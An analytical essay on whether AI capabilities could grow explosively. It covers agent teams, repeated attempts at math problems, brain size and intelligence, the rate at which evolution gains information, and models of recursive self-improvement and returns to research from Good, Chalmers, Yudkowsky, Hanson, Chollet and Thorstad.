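Repeated attempts help most with problems that a model can sometimes solve. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 70% after three attempts and 98% after ten. Problems 74 and 126 hardly needed a second attempt. Astra tried 56 of the remaining problems two to five times each, for a total of 172 attempts, and solved none of them.

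The main run also accidentally tested a larger budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI calculated costs using a cheaper model's prices, and Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Nearly doubling the budget added one solution, the $405 disproof of problem 1, which Epoch AI left out of the score.

These results may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

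The list of solved problems has since grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Epoch AI gives no costs for those, so we can't tell from the list how much of the progress came from a better model and how much from a larger budget.

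### Running more copies

The simplest way to use many copies is to have each attempt the task alone and keep the best result. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely they vary), the expected best of N attempts is approximately:

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The best result improves very slowly as the number of attempts grows. On average, the best of 10 attempts is about 1.5σ above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5σ and the best of 1,000 about 3.2σ. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, 50 agents working alone achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 did.

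Copies that work together can divide a task and share discoveries, but they have to coordinate. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling a team more than quadruples the number of pairs that might need to talk. Agents also repeat each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that were improving the same program and could read each other's notes. Within 13 minutes, both had built the same two features. One had posted a claim to the second feature, but the other built it anyway. Human researchers also duplicate work and spend time in meetings, which is partly why doubling their number less than doubles progress.

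Wang and colleagues found that 100 agents did better when split into ten teams of ten than when working alone or as a single team. The ten teams scored 27% higher than agents working alone, on average over 12 tasks, and 8% to 30% higher than the single team on the four tasks where both ran. On all four, the team of 100 also scored lower than a team of 64. Sharing clearly helped in teams of ten, since on the network task the average team scored 79.0, while the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1. But every task had an automatic scorer, which makes it easy to choose the best team's answer. Choosing the best of ten business plans would be harder because there is no such scorer.

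*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) suggests a similar size for teams that build web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. This is weaker evidence, because an agent might use fewer tokens by doing less work.

Teamwork can also make results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams given the same amount of computation, in 260 set-ups. The largest gain from using a team was 81%, on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On a planning task where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task. Better models may therefore gain less from teamwork on today's tasks, though harder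 tasks would leave more room for teams to help.

OpenAI has used far larger groups. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI said that roughly 10,000 agents had worked on a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, at a cost of "millions of dollars". The agents produced a proof that the equations can break down, which OpenAI says took about 88 hours, 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages. One copy writing 54 tokens a second would need 76 years to write that much. OpenAI encouraged separate groups to try different approaches and later passed useful ideas between them, so the agents worked more like many teams than one huge one. Lean confirmed the proof, but Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* quotes a physicist who doubted that any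 person had completely verified it yet. The result doesn't show that the task needed 10,000 agents.

### What identical copies share

Copies of a model have the same weights, so when a developer trains one copy in a new skill, the others can gain it as soon as their operators install the update, whereas people each have to learn a colleague's skills individually. Copies can still specialise because each has different instructions and a different record of its work, as happened in the organisation that Zarov and colleagues trained.

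Copies of a model also share blind spots because they have the same weights. Suppose three advisers each answer 20% of questions wrongly. A majority vote is wrong only 10.4% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if they all make the same mistakes, however many advisers there are. Copies of a model fall somewhere between these cases, because their answers vary by chance but they all have the same gaps in knowledge.

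destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many* reports research in which teams of different models did better than teams of a single model. The models had complementary strengths, so this doesn't prove that shared mistakes held the uniform teams back. It does suggest that an operator with a large budget might do well to buy some variety.

### Do bigger brains think better?

In people, brain size is only modestly correlated with intelligence test scores. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* gives a correlation of 0.24 from a large meta-analysis and 0.28 from 18,426 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* cites another large study that found 0.19, and suggests that some earlier estimates were too high because researchers published strong results more often than weak ones. *Of differing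 methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) notes that meta-analyses have reached considerably different figures.

A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average, or very roughly 10%, would on average score 3.6 points higher on an IQ test. Size cannot be the only factor, because men's brains are substantially larger than women's on average, while the difference in average scores is very small or absent. Healthy adult brains also differ so little in size that the correlation is a poor guide to what happens when a machine grows a thousandfold.

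Yudkowsky uses evidence from a longer period to argue against the view that intelligence has logarithmic returns, which implies that millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one. He argues that if each gain in intelligence had needed exponentially more work from evolution, the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans might have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is also limited as evidence about scale, because the brain's organisation changed while its volume roughly tripled over the whole period, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from size.

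### People learn from less

A serious objection is that people learn from far less data than AI models do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in twenty years. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or 11 trillion words, some 50,000 times as many. If a person can learn to reason from so little, a machine that needs so much more probably lacks a good way of learning, and extra computation may not supply one.

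The comparison is slightly unfair, because children also learn from what they see, touch and try, and they start with brains shaped by evolution. A stronger reply is that training methods keep improving. Ord cites Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, while the compute developers use grows fourfold. Together, these have the same effect as increasing compute twelvefold each year. By the 2020 formula, fourfold annual growth alone would halve the loss in ten years, while twelvefold growth would halve it in about five and a half.

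The threefold figure is uncertain. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That range corresponds to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement a year.

Ord objects that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach each point on the curve without making the curve less steep. This may not be true of all of them. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and could attribute less than a hundredfold of it to improvements that also work at small scale. Much of the rest came from changes whose advantage grows with the amount of computation, such as the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Some gains in efficiency therefore depend on having more computation.

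These estimates measure computation, but the objection is about data. A new method could halve the computation and still need as much text. Computation can replace some of the missing data when a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check, such as proofs in Lean. This is harder in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly.

Ord also sees a reason to expect more from computation later. The human mind shows that much more efficient learning is possible. A person or an AI system that discovers how to do it could apply it in data centres that companies built for today's wasteful methods. The longer the discovery takes, the more computation will be available when it comes.

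## How fast does evolution create structure?

Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to the human brain, which learns with an efficiency that AI developers would like to match. According to the argument from self-redesign, it took so long because selection is a slow method, and a designer who can plan ahead should do better. However, estimates of how fast selection works differ by a factor of more than 10,000, and a slow process can still produce good results.

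### A search without a plan

Offspring differ slightly from their parents because of mutations, which are errors in copying DNA. In sexual species, each child also gets a new mixture of its parents' genes. Some of these differences help an individual leave more offspring, who inherit them, so they become more common. This makes natural selection an optimisation process, and *Cells as the first data scientists* compares it to a search algorithm.

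A mutation is no more likely to appear because it would be useful, and selection can't preserve a change because a later one might make it useful. Suppose a better eye needs two changes, and each is useless without the other. If each has a one-in-100-million chance of appearing in a newborn, both appear together in one birth in 10¹⁶. An engineer could make both changes at once. Evolution's odds improve if the first change is harmless, because it may spread by luck and still be present when the second appears. If the first change is harmful, selection tends to remove it.

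Biologists often picture evolution as movement across a landscape in which each point is a possible genome and its height is the genome's fitness, or expected number of offspring. A population climbs by small steps and stops at the top of a hill, even if a higher one is nearby. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) illustrates the problem with a mathematical model from the 1980s. If every DNA letter has an independent effect, the population always reaches the best possible genome, which means changing about three quarters of the letters in a random starting sequence. If the effect of each letter depends on all the others, a population with a genome of five million letters gets stuck after about 17 improvements, with all but one letter in 300,000 still random.

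Real genomes fall somewhere between those extremes. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) describes another problem, which is that on some fitness landscapes evolution can take infeasibly long to reach even a local peak.

### Measuring design in bits

Shaking the parts of a car in an enormous box would almost never produce anything that drives. Yudkowsky uses this example in his essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* to show how unlikely a working design is to arise by chance. We can measure this improbability in bits. A result that chance would produce with probability p represents −log₂(p) bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so picking one design from eight equally likely ones takes three bits.

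Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, considers a species in which half the individuals have blue eyes and half have brown. If blue-eyed individuals are 20% more likely to survive, the whole species will eventually have blue eyes. Selection will then have fixed one of two equally common options, which is one bit of information. If each child copies one parent's eye colour, the ratio of blue to brown grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. Reaching 99% blue takes about 25 generations, or 500 years in a species with 20-year generations.

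Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, use a broader definition. If many identical populations evolved separately under the same conditions, selection would have put information into any feature that ended up more alike across them than it would have by chance. A site in the genome holds two bits if selection always produces the same one of the four DNA letters there, and a small fraction of a bit if selection only slightly favours one letter.

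### From a third of a bit to ten thousand

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane estimated evolution's speed in 1957. For a new version of a gene to replace an old one, individuals with the old version have to die or fail to reproduce. Haldane calculated that the total number of these "selective deaths" hardly depends on how useful the new version is, because a weaker advantage causes fewer deaths per generation over more generations. The total is often about 30 times the number of organisms in a generation. If a species can sustain the loss of a tenth of each generation this way, one replacement takes 300 generations, or 6,000 years with 20-year generations. Nunney describes this as a limit on the long-term rate of evolution.

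In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura expressed the deaths as bits of information. He showed that a species gains information in proportion to the fitness it sacrifices while new gene versions replace old ones. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) credits him with pointing out that Haldane's cost is exactly the information gained. Kimura put the sacrifice at 0.199, and dividing that by the natural logarithm of 2 gives 0.29 bits a generation. He estimated that animals had gained about 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began.

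Worden reached a similar limit in 1995 by counting offspring. If each pair has N offspring and only two survive to breed, selection can add at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen. The limit applies to all of a species' traits combined, so a bit that goes towards a better immune system is not available for a better brain. Worden admits that his mathematics was not rigorous.

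In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model with a very different result. Each individual has a genome of G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Suppose G is 10,000 and the bits are set at random. The average individual then has 5,000 good bits, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the better half of the population breeds, the average rises by about 40 bits in one generation. Children inherit new mixtures of their parents' genes, which restores most of the variation, so selection can gain nearly as much in the next generation.

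In MacKay's model, the information a sexual population gains each generation is proportional to the standard deviation of fitness, and so to the square root of G, the genome's size in bits. For a human genome with 10⁸ bits of information, the gain would be on the order of 10,000 bits a generation. Without sex, variation comes only from new mutations, and the whole population gains at most about one bit a generation.

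Hledík and colleagues proved a more general upper limit. It equals the population size multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies, and it doubles if selection acts on both parents. For small differences in fitness, the measure is the variance of relative fitness divided by 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. In a sexual population of 10,000 with selection on both parents, if the standard deviation of fitness is 10% of its average, the variance is 0.01 and the limit is about 144 bits a generation.

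For a species with 20-year generations, the estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Assumptions | Bits per generation | Bits per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura | sacrifice of 0.199 | 0.29 | 0.014 |
| Worden | four offspring per pair | at most 1 | 0.05 |
| Hledík and colleagues | 10,000 individuals, 10% variation in fitness | at most 144 | 7 |
| MacKay | 10⁸ bits, half of them good at the start | about 10,000 | 500 |

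The human brain grew most over a period of two million years, or 100,000 generations of 20 years each. At Worden's limit, selection could have added 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, for the body and brain together in that time. Worden concludes that the human brain contains very little new design compared with what it inherited from earlier mammals. MacKay's rate couldn't have lasted that long, because a genome with 10⁸ bits to get right would run out of possible improvements within about 10,000 generations, or 200,000 years.

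Worden considers MacKay's model irrelevant to real organisms. He objects that the parts of an organism have to work together, as the enzymes in a chain of chemical reactions do, so fitness should multiply their contributions rather than add them. But multiplying numbers ranks individuals in the same order as adding their logarithms, so if the better half survives, sums and products can give much the same result unless one factor is zero. His stronger objections are that many changes help only in combination with particular others, and that good gene versions must arise before they can spread.

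MacKay also assumed far more variation than real populations have. Two people differ at about one DNA letter in a thousand. If only a thousandth of the 10⁸ bits vary, the square-root rule gives a few hundred bits a generation.

But the limits of about one bit are probably too strict as well. Hledík and colleagues explain that Kimura and Worden treated evolution as if chance played no part. In such models, selection has to spread a gene version through the whole population, which takes a lot of selection for each bit gained. Weak selection on many genes at once takes much less. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, each with a good and a bad version. Selection on each gene was so weak that the gene held less than a tenth of a bit, but together the genes held 88 bits, although fitness varied by only about 4%. This case is realistic because many traits depend on large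 numbers of genes with small effects. The true rate for a species like ours could therefore be well above one bit a generation, but nobody has measured it.

### Bacteria that learned to eat citrate

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from nearly identical cells. His laboratory has fed them a little glucose each day, in a liquid that also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability to do so after about 31,500 generations, or around 15 years. At 20 years a generation, that many generations would take 630,000 years.

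Each population had produced billions of mutations, enough to try almost every single-letter change many times over, so a lack of mutations doesn't explain the delay. Lenski's colleague Zachary Blount restarted the experiment with frozen cells from different generations, and only cells from about generation 20,000 onwards produced new citrate eaters. Earlier mutations had apparently made the ability more likely to evolve. A duplication then put a copy of an existing gene next to a switch that works in oxygen, which let the cells eat citrate. The first citrate eaters grew poorly on it and became common only after further mutations improved the ability.

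This is a good example of how long evolution can take when a new ability needs several changes, but it doesn't show how fast evolution can go. In 2016 another laboratory reported that *E. coli* could acquire the ability within about 100 generations when citrate was nearly the only food available. In Lenski's flasks, cells gained an immediate advantage from small improvements in their use of glucose, so there was much less pressure to use the citrate.

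### Yudkowsky's history of design

*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* divides the history of life into periods according to what did the designing. It distinguishes the products, such as cats and butterflies, from the process that makes them. For most of that history, the products became far more complicated while the process hardly changed.

1. The first replicators appeared by accident, and natural selection began with them.
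2. A few of selection's products then improved selection itself. Cells and DNA did so, and sex let useful genes from different ancestors combine. Yudkowsky compares these to ideas that a good programmer would have in the first ten minutes of planning a system.
3. Animal brains could learn within a lifetime, but what they learned was mostly lost when the animal died. Their abilities were also narrow. A beaver can build a dam but can't work out how to build a beehive.
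4. Human brains could design almost anything, and language and writing let each generation start from the last one's work. Yudkowsky says that a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, whereas selection needs millions of years for a complex new design.

So far, people have improved their tools and methods without redesigning their own brains, but a machine able to rewrite itself could redesign its own intelligence.

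The contrast in the last step is real, but an afternoon understates the time behind the programmer's work. Thousands of people took decades to develop the programming language, the computer and the standard methods, and evolution took much longer to produce the programmer's brain. A fair comparison would also count the time evolution takes to reuse old parts, which can be short, as the faster citrate experiment showed.

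### A speed limit that failed

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a 2007 post, Yudkowsky tried to prove that natural selection had reached its limit long ago. He accepted the figure of about one bit a generation for mammals and added a limit on how much information selection can protect. Copying errors damage about one DNA letter in 100 million each generation. Yudkowsky argued that it takes one death to remove each harmful mutation, so mammals could protect only about 100 million letters. At two bits a letter, a human's meaningful DNA would have to fit into 25 megabytes.

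He then wrote a simulation to check the argument, and the results didn't match it. The LessWrong Wiki explains that one death can remove several harmful mutations at once, because the individuals with the most mutations are the most likely to die. If the average individual has N harmful mutations, removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by roughly the square root of N. With random mating and perfect selection, the amount of DNA a species can protect is about one divided by the square of the error rate. For mammals, this is 10¹⁶ letters, over three million times the length of the human genome, which is too high to be a practical limit.

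Yudkowsky added a warning to the post and asked readers not to cite his calculation. He still thought that species gain only a few bits a generation, because this seemed to fit the observed pace of evolution. His wider claim that people design faster than evolution rests on foresight and on how quickly a person can try out an idea, so it does not depend on the calculation.

### In evolution's defence

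Evolution takes at least a generation to test a new design, but it runs many tests at once, since each of Earth's roughly 10³⁰ bacteria is a test. The limit Hledík and colleagues derived rises in proportion to population size, so a large population can gain more information from the same variation in fitness. *Information Geometry 16* gives a related mathematical result, that a population "learns" faster when its members vary more in fitness.

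Evolution has also improved its own mechanisms more than the phrase "blind search" suggests. In MacKay's model, sex raises the rate of information gain from about one bit a generation to thousands. Cells also evolved ways to repair their DNA, which let longer genomes survive copying errors. Yudkowsky includes such improvements in his history but considers them rare. Even if they were rare, they may have made a very large difference.

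Brains, too, are partly a way round the limits of selection. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that there is a fundamental limit on how fast information can pass from the environment into the genome, and that learning can get past it. An animal that can learn where to find water doesn't need genes that specify where every pond is. *No Speed Limit For Evolution* criticises both Worden and MacKay for ignoring what people pass on through culture.

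Culture has also changed human genes. After people began keeping cattle, mutations that let adults digest milk became common in several populations within a few thousand years. Once our ancestors had tools and speech, selection probably favoured brains that were better at learning to use them, and those brains could support more elaborate tools and speech. The brain therefore evolved somewhat as culture grew, but each round of this feedback took many generations.

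The best defence of evolution as a way to design things is that it has made things engineers can't. An *E. coli* cell can turn sugar and a few salts into a complete copy of itself in about an hour, and no engineer has built a machine from scratch that can do anything similar. Engineers sometimes use evolution themselves when they can't plan a design well enough. The chemist Frances Arnold shared a Nobel Prize in 2018 for improving enzymes by making random changes to their genes, testing the results and repeating the process with the best ones. Software has since made it much easier to design proteins deliberately, with the help of what designers learned from natural proteins.

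A count of bits doesn't measure any of these achievements. Kimura's figure for 500 million years of animal evolution, 12.5 megabytes, is smaller than many phone apps. A bit that determines eye colour counts as much as one that determines whether an animal can see. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagined a mostly random program in which someone had chosen only a few of the bits. Nearly all of the code might still do something useful, because the chosen bits would interact with the rest.

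## Why might a system that redesigns itself go faster still?

A program that can design AI could improve its own ability to do so, so each round of improvement might make the next one quicker. Progress would speed up only if the program improved faster than the remaining problems got harder. People disagree about whether this would happen, and a simple model of growth makes the disagreement easier to follow.

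### What evolution and people leave alone

Natural selection improved its own methods without foresight. People have improved their tools but have not redesigned their brains, so a physicist today has far better instruments than Newton had but much the same kind of brain. Yudkowsky points out that agriculture, science and computers all brought compounding gains, but that nobody could use those gains to enlarge a brain, speed up its neurons or rewrite its basic ways of learning.

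An AI system could improve its own design, which could make it better at designing further improvements. It would probably do this by helping to invent a better training method, which its developers would use to train a successor. It probably wouldn't edit itself line by line, because a language model's abilities lie in billions of weights that nobody knows how to rewrite by hand.

People already do something similar with computers. Engineers have used them to design chips for decades, so better chips help to produce better chips. But human thought is still a step in that loop, and it is no faster than it was in Newton's day. AI that could take over this step would remove the one part that nobody has been able to improve, though slow steps such as manufacturing would remain.

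### Good's machine and Chalmers's premises

In *The Scientist Speculates*, Good (1962) imagined engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought they could then build one with a baby's intelligence at many times the expense, and a "baby Newton" for slightly more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In his better-known paper three years later, Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

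Good called the resulting explosion unquestionable. Chalmers broke the argument into premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say where it goes wrong:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If so, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

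By "soon" Chalmers means within decades. Each premise also assumes that nothing stops the designers from using their abilities. Possible obstacles include a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to continue. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of willingness, which could affect the machines as well as people.

The second premise depends on how developers build the first human-level AI. Some methods can't be extended to produce greater intelligence. For example, getting better at reproduction doesn't give parents cleverer children, and copying a human brain more accurately doesn't make the copy cleverer than the original. But developers can usually improve a program or a training method, so Chalmers expects human-level AI either to come from a method they can extend or to help them find one.

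The argument depends most on its third premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each system can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 rounds, the latest system is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first, on whatever scale makes such numbers meaningful. But if the gain halves each round, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point, even though the improvements never stop.

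Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) replies that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still couldn't have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right, because one example can't show that gains stay proportional for 49 rounds, and intelligence is not the same as skill at designing AI.

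Chalmers partly anticipated the second criticism. The argument does not need a notion of general intelligence if some narrower ability, such as programming, improves itself in this way and other abilities improve along with it. How closely they would follow is an open question. A system might become vastly better at programming but only a little better at diplomacy.

In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and regretted that none of them had concentrated on it. He also repeated a parody that a teacher in one of his audiences had suggested. A "superteacher" could teach better than any existing teacher, and since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, it could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the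 pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. AI design may not have those limits, but this needs evidence, because the parody has the same form as Good's argument.

### The speed explosion

In the speed explosion, the designers get faster but no cleverer. Suppose AI designers of human ability need two years of thinking to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then move to the new computers, think twice as fast and finish the next two years of thinking in one. Later doublings take six months, three months and so on:

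2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. According to Chalmers, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the argument in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave the version with these numbers in 1996. Yudkowsky later marked his article obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends.

But designers have to wait for somebody to make the chips. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold speed-up, would leave only 34 hours of the four years. The eleventh would have to take 17 hours, including manufacture, whereas an advanced chip normally spends months in the factory. If each doubling also required half a year of manufacturing that nobody could shorten, the first ten would take about nine years. After that, speed would double roughly every half-year, which is very fast growth, but the time between doublings would stop shrinking.

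The starting assumption has also failed in its simplest form, since clock rates have barely risen for twenty years. The calculation passes 10,000 times human speed, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares estimated for transistors, about three and a half hours before its end. It reaches infinity only because it ignores physical limits. A loop that stopped at 10,000 would still leave the designers far faster than people.

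Chalmers notes that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent but work well together. If each new system were twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last, and no physical limit applied, both speed and intelligence would grow without bound within the same four years.

### How the strength of the feedback sets the pace

A single equation can describe all these cases:

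dA/dt = c × A^k

A is the system's ability, and dA/dt is how fast that ability grows. The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent k measures how strongly current ability speeds up further improvement. If k is 1, a system twice as able improves twice as fast. If k is 0, ability doesn't affect the rate.

The time needed to double A is proportional to A divided by its rate of growth, or A^(1−k). Each doubling starts from twice the A of the last one, so it takes 2^(1−k) times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

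| k | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 years | 2,470 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

Ten doublings make A about a thousand times as large, and twenty about a million times. When k is 1.5, the equation gives an infinite A after 3.41 years, just as it did after four years in the speed explosion, where k is 2. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. In an example from Bostrom's 2014 book that Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

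Feedback alone therefore doesn't imply acceleration. When k is 0.5, a better system improves faster in absolute terms, but each doubling still takes longer than the last.

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a process feeding back on itself in this way should either fizzle out or blow up, because anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. This is true of the equation in the very long run, since only k = 1 gives steady exponential growth. But growth can look steady for a long time when k is near 1. If k is 0.95, each doubling takes only 3.5% longer than the last, and after ten doublings the doubling time has risen by 41%. So a moderate pace that lasts for years is less of a coincidence than Yudkowsky suggested.

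How fast a feedback loop grows depends on its delay as well as its strength. Yudkowsky describes the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same factor, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offers this as an illustration, not as evidence about AI. In AI, feedback is slow when it depends on making new chips and fast when it depends on software, which an operator can install on existing machines almost at once.

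### Returns to research

The software loop therefore deserves the closest look. Suppose the amount of hardware is fixed and AI does all the research on AI software. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research by running more or faster copies of the AI. But the next improvement may be harder to find.

Returns to research, or r, measures the balance between these effects. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the research ever done on the problem, not just this year's.

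Suppose past research adds up to 100 years of work by one researcher. The effort needed to double software efficiency, and then to double it again, depends on r:

| r | Total effort at first doubling | Total effort at second doubling | Extra work for each | Time for second doubling compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 1,600 | 300, then 1,200 | twice as long |
| 1 | 200 | 400 | 100, then 200 | the same |
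| 2 | 141 | 200 | 41, then 59 | 0.71 times as long |

In every row, the second doubling takes more work than the first, but the AI researchers are also twice as productive by then. If r is 2, the second doubling takes only 1.41 times as much work, so the researchers finish it faster than the first. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much work, so they finish it more slowly. The threshold is r = 1, and as long as r stays above it, each doubling takes less time than the last. In the growth equation, if A is software efficiency, k equals 2 − 1/r, so an r of 2 corresponds to a k of 1.5.

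An r above 1 means that discoveries still get harder, but more slowly than the researchers get more productive.

The calculation assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles the useful research. *Rebooting the singularity*, a forum post about a paper its author wrote with Tom Davidson of Forethought, defends roughly this assumption. In the discussion that followed, the post's author argued that many copies of Ava, an imaginary talented researcher, would be better than the same number of new recruits, because a laboratory that keeps hiring has to accept weaker candidates. A commenter replied that shared blind spots would soon make each extra copy less useful.

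If doubling efficiency raises useful research by only 60%, the threshold rises, and r has to exceed about 1.5 before growth accelerates. The threshold also rises if research depends on large experiments, because more researchers would then have to share the same chips. More efficient software means some experiments need less computation, but a laboratory may still need full-sized training runs to find out whether a method works at that scale. Economists and AI researchers have tried to measure r, but their results, discussed in the next section, are uncertain.

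### Hanson and the wider economy

The economist Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in 2008, on a blog they both wrote for. Hanson argued that progress comes mostly from many small innovations, which people across the economy make, copy and combine. On this view, a single AI project is unlikely to improve itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind, for much the same reason that no single company could have produced the industrial revolution. The project would do better to trade with others and use their discoveries.

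Yudkowsky's main reply was that history can't settle this, because nobody in the past could use their gains to improve the brain itself. Hanson answered that almost any new development can be described as either unprecedented or familiar. He said that farming and industry had also opened new ways to grow, and that the question was which description was more useful.

The evidence partly supports both sides. Modern AI research draws on the work of thousands of people, and developers learn from one another's results. But a few large innovations, such as the transformer, produced much of the measured gain in efficiency up to 2023.

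Hanson's point is mostly about where the growth would happen. The calculation with r counts all research on AI software, whether one machine does it or a million machines at competing companies do. If r is above 1, the whole industry could accelerate without any one project getting far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky cites Hanson's prediction that machine intelligence would make the world economy double in between a month and a year, whereas it now takes more than twenty years. Even with growth that fast, there would still be more than one competitor.

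### Chollet and the surroundings of a mind

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence depends on its situation. To achieve much, a brain needs a suitable body, an upbringing, a culture and problems that suit its abilities. A human brain in an octopus's body might not even keep the octopus alive. People with exceptionally high IQs rarely make exceptional discoveries, and those who do rely on books, tools and institutions that other people built. So improving one brain, or one program, doesn't improve the wider system that produces most of our intelligence.

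Chalmers had already answered similar objections from other critics. If a body and a culture are essential, developers can put AI in a robot, surround it with other intelligent systems or simulate the environment too, although this would take more resources. Today's models also start with much of human culture because they train on human writing.

The comparison with other animals also counts against a strong version of Chollet's view. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, surrounded by human speech and tools, and the chimpanzees did not learn to talk or do science. The brain therefore matters as well as the surroundings.

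A weaker version of Chollet's objection still holds. An AI scientist needs a laboratory to test a new material, and an AI company needs customers and power stations, all of which improve more slowly than software does. Chollet added that science already builds on its own results, yet seems to need exponentially more resources to keep up a steady rate of progress. The same pattern would be a serious problem for self-improving AI, and Thorstad develops this argument in more detail.

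### Thorstad and the harder ideas

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, drug companies won US approval for more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research. By the 2000s, they won approval for less than one. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI can't solve this, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

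He is right that discoveries get harder, but r already accounts for this, and his two examples put r on opposite sides of 1. If we count drugs, r is below 1, because total spending grew faster than the number of drugs. An AI industry like that would slow down even if machines did all the work. In the chip industry, yearly effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, which is just over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. If total effort grew at the same rate as yearly effort, r was about 5. Chip progress didn't accelerate without limit, because people still did most of the research and factories still had to make the chips.

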